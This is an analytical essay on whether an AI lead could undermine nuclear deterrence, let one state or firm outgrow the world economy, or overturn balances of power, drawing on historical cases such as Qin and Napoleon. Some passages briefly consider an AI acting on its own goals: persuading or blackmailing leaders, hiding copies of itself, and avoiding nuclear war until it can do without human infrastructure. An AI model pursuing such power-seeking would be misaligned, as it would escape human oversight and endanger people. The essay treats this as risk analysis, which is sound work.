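Fearon thinks AI could undo nuclear deterrence only by enabling either a first strike that disarms the rival or a nearly perfect defense against retaliation. He doubts it will do either. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons almost simultaneously, which involves thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions.

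The next table shows how demanding this is. It assumes that the follower has 100 launchers with one missile each, and that the leader's chance of destroying any one launcher doesn't depend on whether it destroys the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that no missile gets through, without missile defense | The same, if defenses stop 90% of surviving missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Under 0.01% | 37% |
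| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

A strike and a defense reinforce each other, so the leader doesn't need to perfect either. But real failures may not be independent. One kind of decoy that fooled the leader's sensors could save dozens of launchers, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The leader also wouldn't know which row of the table described its situation. Fearon can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation that nobody can test.

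*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a rule for first strikes under which a leader with a 37% chance of success should attack only if it would gain at least 1.7 times as much from winning as it would lose from retaliation.

Fearon also warns against assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If a state disconnects its nuclear command system from outside networks, someone imagines an AI that brainwashes the officers, and if it smuggles bombs into the leading state's cities to get around missile defenses, someone imagines an AI that catches every smuggler. Fearon argues that anyone who really expected such an AI should try to stop all work on it everywhere rather than race to build it first, because nobody could trust even their own government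 with so much power.

He suggests some limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. It could not predict which route a general will choose by tossing coins in private, or turn a brilliant weapon design into an army without factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. The second limit would matter less if AIs and robots did most of that work, but they would still need time to build the weapons.

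### Geist on finding hidden forces

In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks better sensors and faster computers can't be relied on to make this possible. Lin (2025) explains why in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name.

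Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore, and any evidence for that theory might be false too.

The computation can also take too long. Suppose sensors detect 30 vehicles, each of which may be a launcher or a decoy, and the clues about them are so interdependent that a computer has to check every combination. There are about a billion combinations for 30 vehicles and about a billion billion for 60. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more vehicles in the same time.

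Lin notes that this kind of result applies to the hardest cases. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and a computer can often find an approximate answer quickly. An approximate answer could still miss a submarine, but a leader with good missile defenses might be able to tolerate a few misses. Geist's argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that a leader can't count on finding everything than for the claim that the leader will fail.

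The hiding side also has the advantage of testing its tricks on its own forces, while the attacker has to guess how they work. When radar exposed bombers, for instance, their crews flew lower and jammed it. Geist expects AI to make deception more effective too. Another review of his book, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), calls his "fog-of-war machines" one of the book's most inventive ideas. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this idea with the fear that superintelligence will make a disarming strike possible.

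### The best case for the leader

Nuclear retaliation has remained viable partly because it costs less than stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could reverse this. AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. If the leader's interceptors fell to $100,000 each while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could afford to build more interceptors than the follower could build missiles.

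Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales, mostly for desk work. Even if AI eliminated all these costs, total spending would fall only to between a half and a third of its present level. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks many parts could become much cheaper, because their prices mostly reflect design and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

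With cheaper satellites, the leader might be able to watch whole oceans. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers might find submarines near the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave reasons to doubt that this would work. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, and a navy can confuse its pursuers by playing recordings of submarines underwater. But they also said the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and 1980s, so a navy's submarines can be trackable for years and later become hard to find again.

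Mobile launchers on land may be more exposed to a sudden advance in AI. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and a better AI could search them without any visible change to warn a rival. Even after a launcher is found, though, it may move before a missile arrives. If the rival realizes it needs to, it can also put up netting, build decoys and drive its launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

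Missile defense gives more warning, since thousands of interceptors are hard to hide and take years to build. Winter-Levy writes that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. If costs fell tenfold, the system would cost $350 billion, less than half of one year's American military spending. But a state facing a good missile defense can deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, partly because it is concerned about American defenses.

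The leader could also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Nuclear powers protect against this with duplicate systems, deep bunkers and procedures that still work if the capital is lost. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters that tell their commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed. A cyberattack might still delay retaliation long enough for the leader to find and destroy the launchers with other weapons. But the leader couldn't test the cyberattack on the real network without risking discovery, which could start a war.

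Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He expects AI propaganda to leave populations more divided and distrustful rather than obedient to one master. But an attacker wouldn't have to persuade a population if it could win over the few people who can order a launch, or help a friendlier faction replace them. Autocrats might make this easier by using AI to depend less on soldiers who could disobey. It is hard to say how persuasive a superintelligence could be, so this may be the hardest route to rule out.

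### Speed, and how much damage is too much

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to produce an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere, and it would have to undermine their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The paper doesn't predict that both conditions will hold. It argues that people who want the United States to race already assume they will, and should therefore expect nuclear rivals to risk a war to stop the project. An essay in Lawfare presents a similar dilemma. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if it doesn't survive, every country is in greater danger.

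Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. A leap within weeks could leave a rival's forces vulnerable for a time without the rival knowing. The leading state would still have to act before that period ended. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and might not order an attack even if he did.

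A leader may benefit even from a strike that leaves its rival some nuclear weapons. Most academic theorists think destroying 90% of a rival's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. That 90% reduction is like the fall from 1,000 to 100 in the auction example, which let the leader outbid a follower fighting for survival. AI could therefore weaken a follower's bargaining position well before it made retaliation impossible. The follower would keep more of its protection if the leader considered even two cities an unacceptable loss.

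### Horowitz on confidence and stability

States may also react dangerously to the fear of losing their deterrent, whether or not the fear is justified. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines strategic stability as a situation in which no state feels pressure to start or escalate a war it doesn't want. He considers specific military uses of AI, not AGI, and finds reasonable arguments on both sides but very little evidence.

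Horowitz concludes that whether a state gives AI a role in its launch decisions depends largely on how confident it is that it can retaliate. A confident state has little reason to do so, but one that feels vulnerable, as North Korea or Pakistan might, will be more tempted to automate its warnings or its response. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. An officer who trusted AI too much might not have questioned such a warning.

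He expects this danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a technology more than it deserves. Accidents may then make them trust it too little, until they learn from experience what it can do. If AI keeps changing every few months, however, armed forces may never reach that stage.

Efforts to protect a deterrent can also cause accidents. Winter-Levy warns that states may drive their launchers faster, communicate with them less, or give local commanders the authority to fire. These measures could preserve parity but make war more likely.

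### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945, when it tested its first atomic bomb, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. But its arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A crew needed about two days to assemble a bomb, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them in early 1948.

In May 1949 an American military committee led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The American nuclear monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The United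 States responded to the blockade with an airlift.

The United States had reasons for restraint besides weakness. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war. The Americans also thought they had more time. As late as September 1949, a CIA report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union.

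The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows that being the only country with a revolutionary weapon doesn't automatically lead to world dominance. It is weaker evidence about a leader that could use its advantage on a large scale, because the American arsenal didn't pass 1,000 bombs until 1953, when the Soviet Union already had its own. A trained AI can be copied much faster than a country could make plutonium in the 1940s, and it might help to govern conquered territory, which bombs cannot do. An AI acting on its own goals might also lack the scruples of American leaders. But an AI leader today would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons, so it would start in a worse position than the United States did against the Soviet Union in 1945.

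### Safe from conquest, but not equal

States that fell far behind in AI could end up like North Korea, which is very hard to conquer but has little say in how the rest of the world works. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Such a state might control the seas and space, draw away its rivals' allies and dictate the terms of trade. It could also take what it wanted in steps too small for a rival to risk nuclear war over.

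Dominance through AI would have limits against a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they can't make it give up its nuclear weapons. But a leader that couldn't coerce such a rival might still outgrow it.

Several powers could remain safe from conquest even if one of them made most of the world's important decisions. Political scientists would probably call that world unipolar, as many did the world after the Soviet collapse, even though Russia and China still had nuclear weapons. Parity would survive only in the sense that no power could conquer the others, and people who want parity for the sake of a fair share of influence would get much less than they hoped for.

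### Actors without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to be much more useful against states without them. Drones helped Azerbaijan retake territory in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and the first state to make good military use of AGI might gain more than Azerbaijan did. He guesses that once several states have AGI, defenders will benefit most, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. This would help a state less if its attacker had the only army with AGI.

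Many of these states rely on a nuclear ally. But in a contest over who will accept more risk, the ally has to endanger its own cities for another state's survival, which it probably values less than its own. The guarantee also offers no protection from the ally itself. Japan and South Korea, for example, would have little defense if the United States used an AI lead to dictate terms to them.

Firms depend on their governments and the law for protection. A government would be very unlikely to risk nuclear war over one company's data center, and its missiles cannot stop a domestic rival from overtaking that company. Nuclear deterrence could therefore keep the United States and China from conquering each other even if one company came to control all the AI in each country.

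An AI system that works for a state has that state's protection for as long as the state wants to keep the system. An AI acting alone would have to rely on hidden copies, money or human allies. It would also be harder to deter, because it has no cities to lose. But it would need power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war could destroy, so it might avoid such a war until it could manage without them. Nuclear weapons would be of little use against an AI already running on the defending state's own computers.

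## Whether the leader's economy could outgrow all others

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country could come to dominate its rivals without any fighting, gaining a decisive strategic advantage, if it eventually produced nearly everything the world makes. He calls the argument speculative, and he considers only the economics, not whether rivals would attack the country to stop it.

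### When larger economies grow faster

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes, so one that starts eight times as large as the other is still eight times as large a century later.

Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do all the work people do. Today a country that keeps building factories runs out of workers for them. If it could build the workers too, more output would bring more labor, which would bring more output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why growth would then accelerate. Twice as many factories would make twice as many products, and output would more than double if the larger population of AIs also made production any more efficient.

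Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose k is 0.02 a year, and two economies that share nothing start at sizes 1.0 and 0.8. At first, the larger one grows by 2% a year and the smaller one by 1.6%.

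| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 49 | 50 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

The follower is always 12.5 years behind the leader on the same path. The ratio between their economies rises because the leader grows more in each successive 12.5 years, just as a fixed lag in AI research leaves a larger gap when progress is faster.

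The equation makes the leader's output infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so it can show a tendency but can't predict a date. The argument still works if growth stops far short of infinity. At today's growth of about 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead of it. If it is still 14 years ahead when both economies are doubling every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

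### Trade and the threshold of half

Countries trade, so their growth doesn't depend only on their own output. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that the largest trading bloc would pull ahead, not the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded as one bloc, it would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. According to the equation, if the bloc grew by 3% a year at first and the United States by 1%, the American share would fall below 5% within 30 years.

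To outgrow a united rest of the world, a country therefore has to start with more than half of world output. It could start with less if the others split into blocs, each smaller than it.

Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise to about 73%. But Britain took four centuries and never came close to half, so the comparison shows only that shares can change a lot.

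A bloc might pass half of world output sooner than a single country would. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, so losing even Australia would put the bloc below half.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make more advanced chips.

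Davidson replies that a leader might accept this cost. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. Regaining its earlier output would take about 1.6 doublings, which is 48 years if output doubles every 30 years but only 19 months if it doubles every year. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get terms that let it keep increasing its lead. The reply is weaker if the leader depends on foreign suppliers more than they depend on it, because its output would then fall further than theirs.

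### Why diffusion is the hardest objection

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt technology that others had developed. AI methods have also spread quickly between companies.

To see how much this matters, suppose instead that each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus some fraction of the other's, because that fraction of the benefit spreads. The economies again start at 1.0 and 0.8.

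| Fraction of the benefit that spreads | Ratio when the leader has grown 5-fold | Ratio when it has grown 50-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| Half | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| All | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even incomplete diffusion can protect the follower for a long time. If diffusion is 90% complete, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's hardly changes while the leader's economy grows 50-fold.

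Davidson expects a lot of diffusion unless someone works hard to prevent it. An American company with superhuman AI would have plenty of mental labor to sell, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. The company could earn a great deal by having its AI tell German workers how to build better robots with German machines. The new robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for this business, German companies might keep most of the gains.

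Each sale would benefit both companies, but it would also teach the rest of the world how to make the technology, which would reduce America's future share of world output. The seller has little reason to care about that, so the American government would have to block sales that make its own citizens richer, and many Americans would dislike cutting off other democracies. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading.

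He thinks a coalition is most likely to make that effort. The United States and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips to AGI itself to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try, using obedient AIs to run the government and stop the trades that spread technology.

Economists seem to expect the gains from AI to spread. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that in a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, published in October 2026, 54% thought many or nearly all of the G20 economies would benefit significantly from AI over the next ten years. That figure doesn't measure how much each economy would gain relative to the leader.

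### Would the winners split again?

Members of a winning bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later form their own bloc and outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer that no bloc ever form.

Davidson finds two replies especially convincing. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, could hold the bloc together if no smaller group within it had an equally strong cause of its own. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He adds that members might use AI to bind themselves to stay together, or might take the risk.

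The second reply assumes that the government stays in charge. One reader pointed out that if a few people came to own most of the wealth, they might have little reason to keep sharing it with other citizens.

### Kokotajlo's case for a six-month lead

Kokotajlo expects leaks and copying to stay slow, so he thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. He thinks a country six months ahead would have time to build an advanced robot industry. By the time its rivals had similar AI, the country might own more than half of the world's capital, measured by how useful that capital is for further growth, and could then stop trading and outgrow them. He argues that this could work for China, or perhaps even Israel, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he concedes that the United States has over ten times Israel's computing power and would probably catch up quickly in AI.

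His argument depends on how quickly the leader's factories and robots could multiply. The table shows the leader's share of world capital after six months if everyone else's capital stays the same.

| Leader's starting share | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 17% | 77% |
| 25% | 32% | 57% | 96% |

Davidson agreed that a leader could outgrow the rest if it got past half in time. He was less confident that capital would double in under three months so soon after the intelligence explosion. Even a superintelligence would need time to build machines, and he thought it would take many months to replace a supplier such as ASML. Such a supplier could also wait and work with the runner-up instead.

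They also disagreed about what it would mean for American companies to build their robots in Germany. Kokotajlo compared the companies to European colonizers, who built mines and railroads in Africa and Asia and kept most of the gains. Davidson replied that Germany could tax whatever the companies produced there. Such taxes would protect Germany as long as it could enforce them against a much stronger country.

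### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up.

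The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled only once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Davidson estimates a doubling time of around a year just after AGI, so he initially thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world. He later thought its chances were better, because it might not need to double its capital faster than that until its AI had improved much further.

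A company could prevent diffusion more easily than a country could, because its managers can refuse a sale that helps a competitor. But it would also have to stop its own government from breaking it up or taking it over, and the government would have strong security reasons to do either.

### Claiming what nobody owns

A leader could also take resources that nobody has claimed. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have far more energy than all other countries combined.

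Davidson doubts that this would necessarily make a leader more dominant. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, especially if others foresaw the danger and claimed their own shares. It would gain more if the first to arrive could keep others out. According to one comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the first actor to build a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the sun, would have a high chance of a decisive advantage. According to another, the difficulty of sending power and data between planets and of surviving radiation might keep any one actor from staying dominant.

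The leader could still make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Technology may eventually stop improving, and followers could then catch up technologically. But if the leader had claimed 90% of the solar system while it produced 90% of world output, followers would have far less energy and material.

An economic lead might become a military one much sooner. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss how an economy twice the size of a rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology. This follows if both are on the same path and output has historically doubled about every 30 years, but not if the larger country just has more people. Nuclear weapons would still protect a poorer rival from conquest, though perhaps less well if most of the leader's industry were in space.

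### Why most economists expect slower growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted in late 2025 and early 2026. They expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year. In a scenario where, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all factory work, they expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. At 3.5%, output takes 20 years to double, which is far too long for Davidson's argument to work. Growth hasn't sped up yet either, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve's median projection for 2027 was 2.4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026).

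Most of these economists accept that AI will improve a great deal. They reject the premise that machines will soon do every task that production needs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks weak links, because a shortage in one of them limits everything else. If machines could do unlimited amounts of the work that makes up a share s of the economy, total output would be multiplied by

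(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Cognitive labor makes up about a third of the American economy. With their value for σ of 0.3, doing all of it with machines at no cost would raise output by only about 19%. This calculation keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out anything that the displaced workers would go on to produce.

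Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that a model fitted to past decades may miss how AI changes research itself.

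In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas grant that explosive growth is possible in theory but argue that it would require several conditions to hold at once. For instance, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make rather than on scarce land or human company. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

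In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) disputes the importance of weak links. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. Using data on what 402 American industries buy from one another, Binder estimated that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year with no new technology, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Reaching that pace would take longer, since electricity generation, for example, would need about four years to double the first time.

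The economy Binder describes grows exponentially, so a large country wouldn't automatically outgrow a small one, but a head start would still matter. If a country with a quarter of the world's industrial output doubled its output twice before any other country began to grow, it would have 57% of the world's output, and it would keep that share if all countries then grew at the same rate.

Binder measures physical output because prices would collapse if machines made everything, and GDP might then rise much less than the number of factories and robots. The economists forecast GDP instead. A country could therefore gain a large industrial lead, and the weapons that come with it, while its GDP growth stayed well below what Davidson's argument seems to require.

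## How often balances of power have lasted

A leader about to win a war or outgrow everyone else would give the others a strong reason to combine against it. Waltz thought states nearly always do so eventually. "Hegemony leads to balance," he wrote in 1993, and he thought it had for many centuries. His theory requires only that states have no government above them and want to survive. They can balance by arming, forming alliances or copying the leader's methods. Waltz's claim is that balance persists, even if states still fight wars.

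### Two great powers or many

Waltz also argued, from 1964 on, that a system with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows its main rival and can respond by its own efforts. With more powers, he thought, states are less certain of one another's strength and of whether an alliance will hold. At first he used "stability" to mean both persistence and peace, a usage that Wohlforth later revived, according to *Unrest Assured*.

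Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer reached the opposite conclusion the same year, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. Two powers can give each other their full attention, but when there are five, each has on average only a quarter of its attention for any one rival, which may be too little to sustain an arms race or a war. Having more powers also creates more ties that cut across their quarrels.

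Deutsch and Singer also used "stability" to mean both persistence and peace, but their argument about attention mainly concerns peace. They were less hopeful about persistence, and thought that even a system of many powers would eventually destroy itself if nothing replaced the states that disappeared, though they considered two hostile blocs even less stable. The Cold War seems to support Waltz, but it is a single case, and nuclear weapons may explain its outcome better than the number of powers does.

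### Three powers and the threshold of half

Suppose three powers hold 40%, 35% and 25% of all military strength, and the stronger side always wins. Any two can beat the third, but each has a reason to let the others survive. If the two strongest destroy the weakest and divide its strength, they end up equal only if the first takes 10 points and the second takes 15. With any other division, one has more than half and can destroy its partner. A power that expects to end up weaker should therefore refuse to join the attack.

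Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose developed the formal theory in *The Balance of Power* (1989). In their model, a state can survive if it is essential, which means it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. All three powers in the example are essential. If the shares were 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%, the smallest state would not be essential, because no coalition would need it to win. The others could divide it up and still be in balance.

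A threatened state can also protect itself by giving up part of its share. If the two strongest powers in the first example threaten the weakest, the weakest can give 10 points to the leader, which then has exactly half. After that, neither the leader nor the other two together can win a war. The leader gains without fighting or having to trust a partner, and the weakest power survives with 15%.

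Once one power has more than 50% of total strength, no coalition can stop it. A leader with 40% passes that threshold if its strength grows by more than half while the others' strength stays the same. That takes about seven months if its strength doubles every year, and less than eight weeks if it doubles every three months.

With only two powers, one always has more than half of the total power unless they are exactly equal. A balance between them therefore has to depend on something other than their shares of power, such as defenses that let the weaker side hold off the stronger. If only the United States and China matter in AI, neither can count on a third power to rescue it.

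Three powers could all survive for a long time and still fight often. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines the few clear historical cases and concludes that three-power systems are more prone to devastating great-power wars than systems with two powers or with more than three. None of the cases is modern, so this is weak evidence about AI.

### A test outside Europe

Political scientists developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European history can't show that it holds everywhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected eight case studies from other times and places. They counted a system as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it, rather than all, since even the Roman Empire had independent neighbors. They also checked whether states had tried to balance and failed. An alliance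 counted as balancing only if its purpose was to stop a state that might come to dominate the whole system. They deliberately tested only whether balances lasted, not whether they kept the peace.

| System | Period studied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated, then collapsed |
| Greek cities and Persia | 5th century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
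| India | About 600–232 BC | The kingdom of Magadha came to rule most of the region |
| China | 656–221 BC | The state of Qin conquered all the others |
| Mediterranean (two studies) | Rise of Rome | Rome dominated for centuries |
| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas each dominated a region until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China was dominant for most of the period |

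One state came to dominate in six of these seven systems, if the Aztec and Inca cases count as one. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) concludes that the same research contradicts any theory in which international systems tend toward balance. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), a review of four books on the subject, also finds strong evidence that balance is not the normal condition.

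No one should treat six in seven as a probability for AI. Great empires leave more records than stalemates do, so historians may know more about the systems that ended in conquest. Dominance also didn't always last. An alliance of Babylonians and Medes took Assyria's capital in 612 BC, about 30 years after the empire was near its largest extent. The dynasty that ruled from Magadha lost power about 50 years after the death of its most famous king, Ashoka. The record is strong evidence against the idea that balances restore themselves in time, but it doesn't show that dominance is permanent.

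### How Qin conquered its rivals

The Chinese case is the most troubling for Waltz, because balancing there had worked for three centuries. Hui recounts in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* that Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate between 656 and 284 BC and failed. For most of that time Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker great powers. An observer in 356 BC would have had good reason to expect the balance to last.

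In 356 BC Qin began a series of reforms. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for merit, gave land to registered men, taxed what they produced, and conscripted them into its army. In the previous three centuries, Qin had started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of the wars it started.

Other states formed alliances in response to those 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. The main problem was free-riding. Every state wanted Qin stopped but preferred that others do it, and many saw a chance to take land from a neighbor in the meantime. The six other great powers fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars. When Qin planned to invade Chu in 279 BC, it asked for a peace agreement with Zhao, the only rival that could still resist it.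 Zhao accepted, and Qin attacked it 17 years later.

The other states also recognized the danger from Qin late. For decades Qi looked more threatening, and Qin helped direct their balancing efforts against Qi. An alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC, which cleared the way for Qin to become the hegemon instead. AI companies or governments could make the same mistake if they combined against the current leader while a quieter rival was improving faster.

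Qin made free-riding worse with bribes and deception. It once offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about a third of a mile) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu agreed but received only six li. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander defeated Qin's army, so Qin bribed officials to spread a rumor that the commander wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory in the system. Hui thinks the other six states together could no longer match it, although the victory of 247 BC suggests that good leadership could still make up some of the difference. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered the six one at a time.

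### Why conquest was harder in Europe

Qin could hold the states it conquered. They already had officials and tax systems, and Qin turned them into prefectures of its own. It also killed captured soldiers in large numbers so that its enemies could not recover.

Suppose the leading state has a strength of 20, eight other states have 10 each, and the leading state conquers them one at a time while the rest do nothing. If it can use everything it captures, it is stronger than all the remaining states combined after four conquests. If it can use only half, it needs five, and if its conquests add nothing to its strength, it needs seven. The harder conquests are to use, the more time the survivors have to realize what is happening and unite against it.

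Hui argues that Europe's rulers were long unable to copy Qin because of how they paid for war. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries and raised money quickly by borrowing heavily and selling public offices, but these practices weakened the state. Both were often close to bankruptcy. They could win battles but seldom absorb the territory they took, so many wars ended roughly where they had begun. On this account, these weaknesses in the strongest states preserved Europe's balance as much as the wisdom of the other states did.

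In the century after the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, Prussia and Russia built more effective armies and administrations. The balance among the great powers survived, but Prussia, Russia and Austria eventually divided up all of Poland. Small states also disappeared from the lands of the Holy Roman Empire, which contained about 300 largely self-governing states in 1648 and are now shared by about ten countries. A balance can last among the strongest actors while most of the others disappear, much as the model by Niou and colleagues implies for states that nobody needs.

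Napoleon came closest to repeating Qin's success. Revolutionary France had introduced conscription and better taxation, and by 1810 it controlled much of Europe. But the revolution had made France an obvious threat from the start, whereas Qin's reforms resembled what its neighbors were already doing. Many of the countries Napoleon conquered also had weaker administrations for him to take over.

New states also helped preserve balances of power. The historian Ludwig Dehio thought that Europe's balance survived because powers on its edges, especially Russia and later the United States, kept entering the contest. Kaufman and colleagues note that an expanding empire can create new opponents by pressing on outsiders, who then organize to resist it. In AI, the newcomers would be laboratories or countries that started late and caught up, but a leader that controlled the supply of chips could keep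 them out.

### American dominance after 1991

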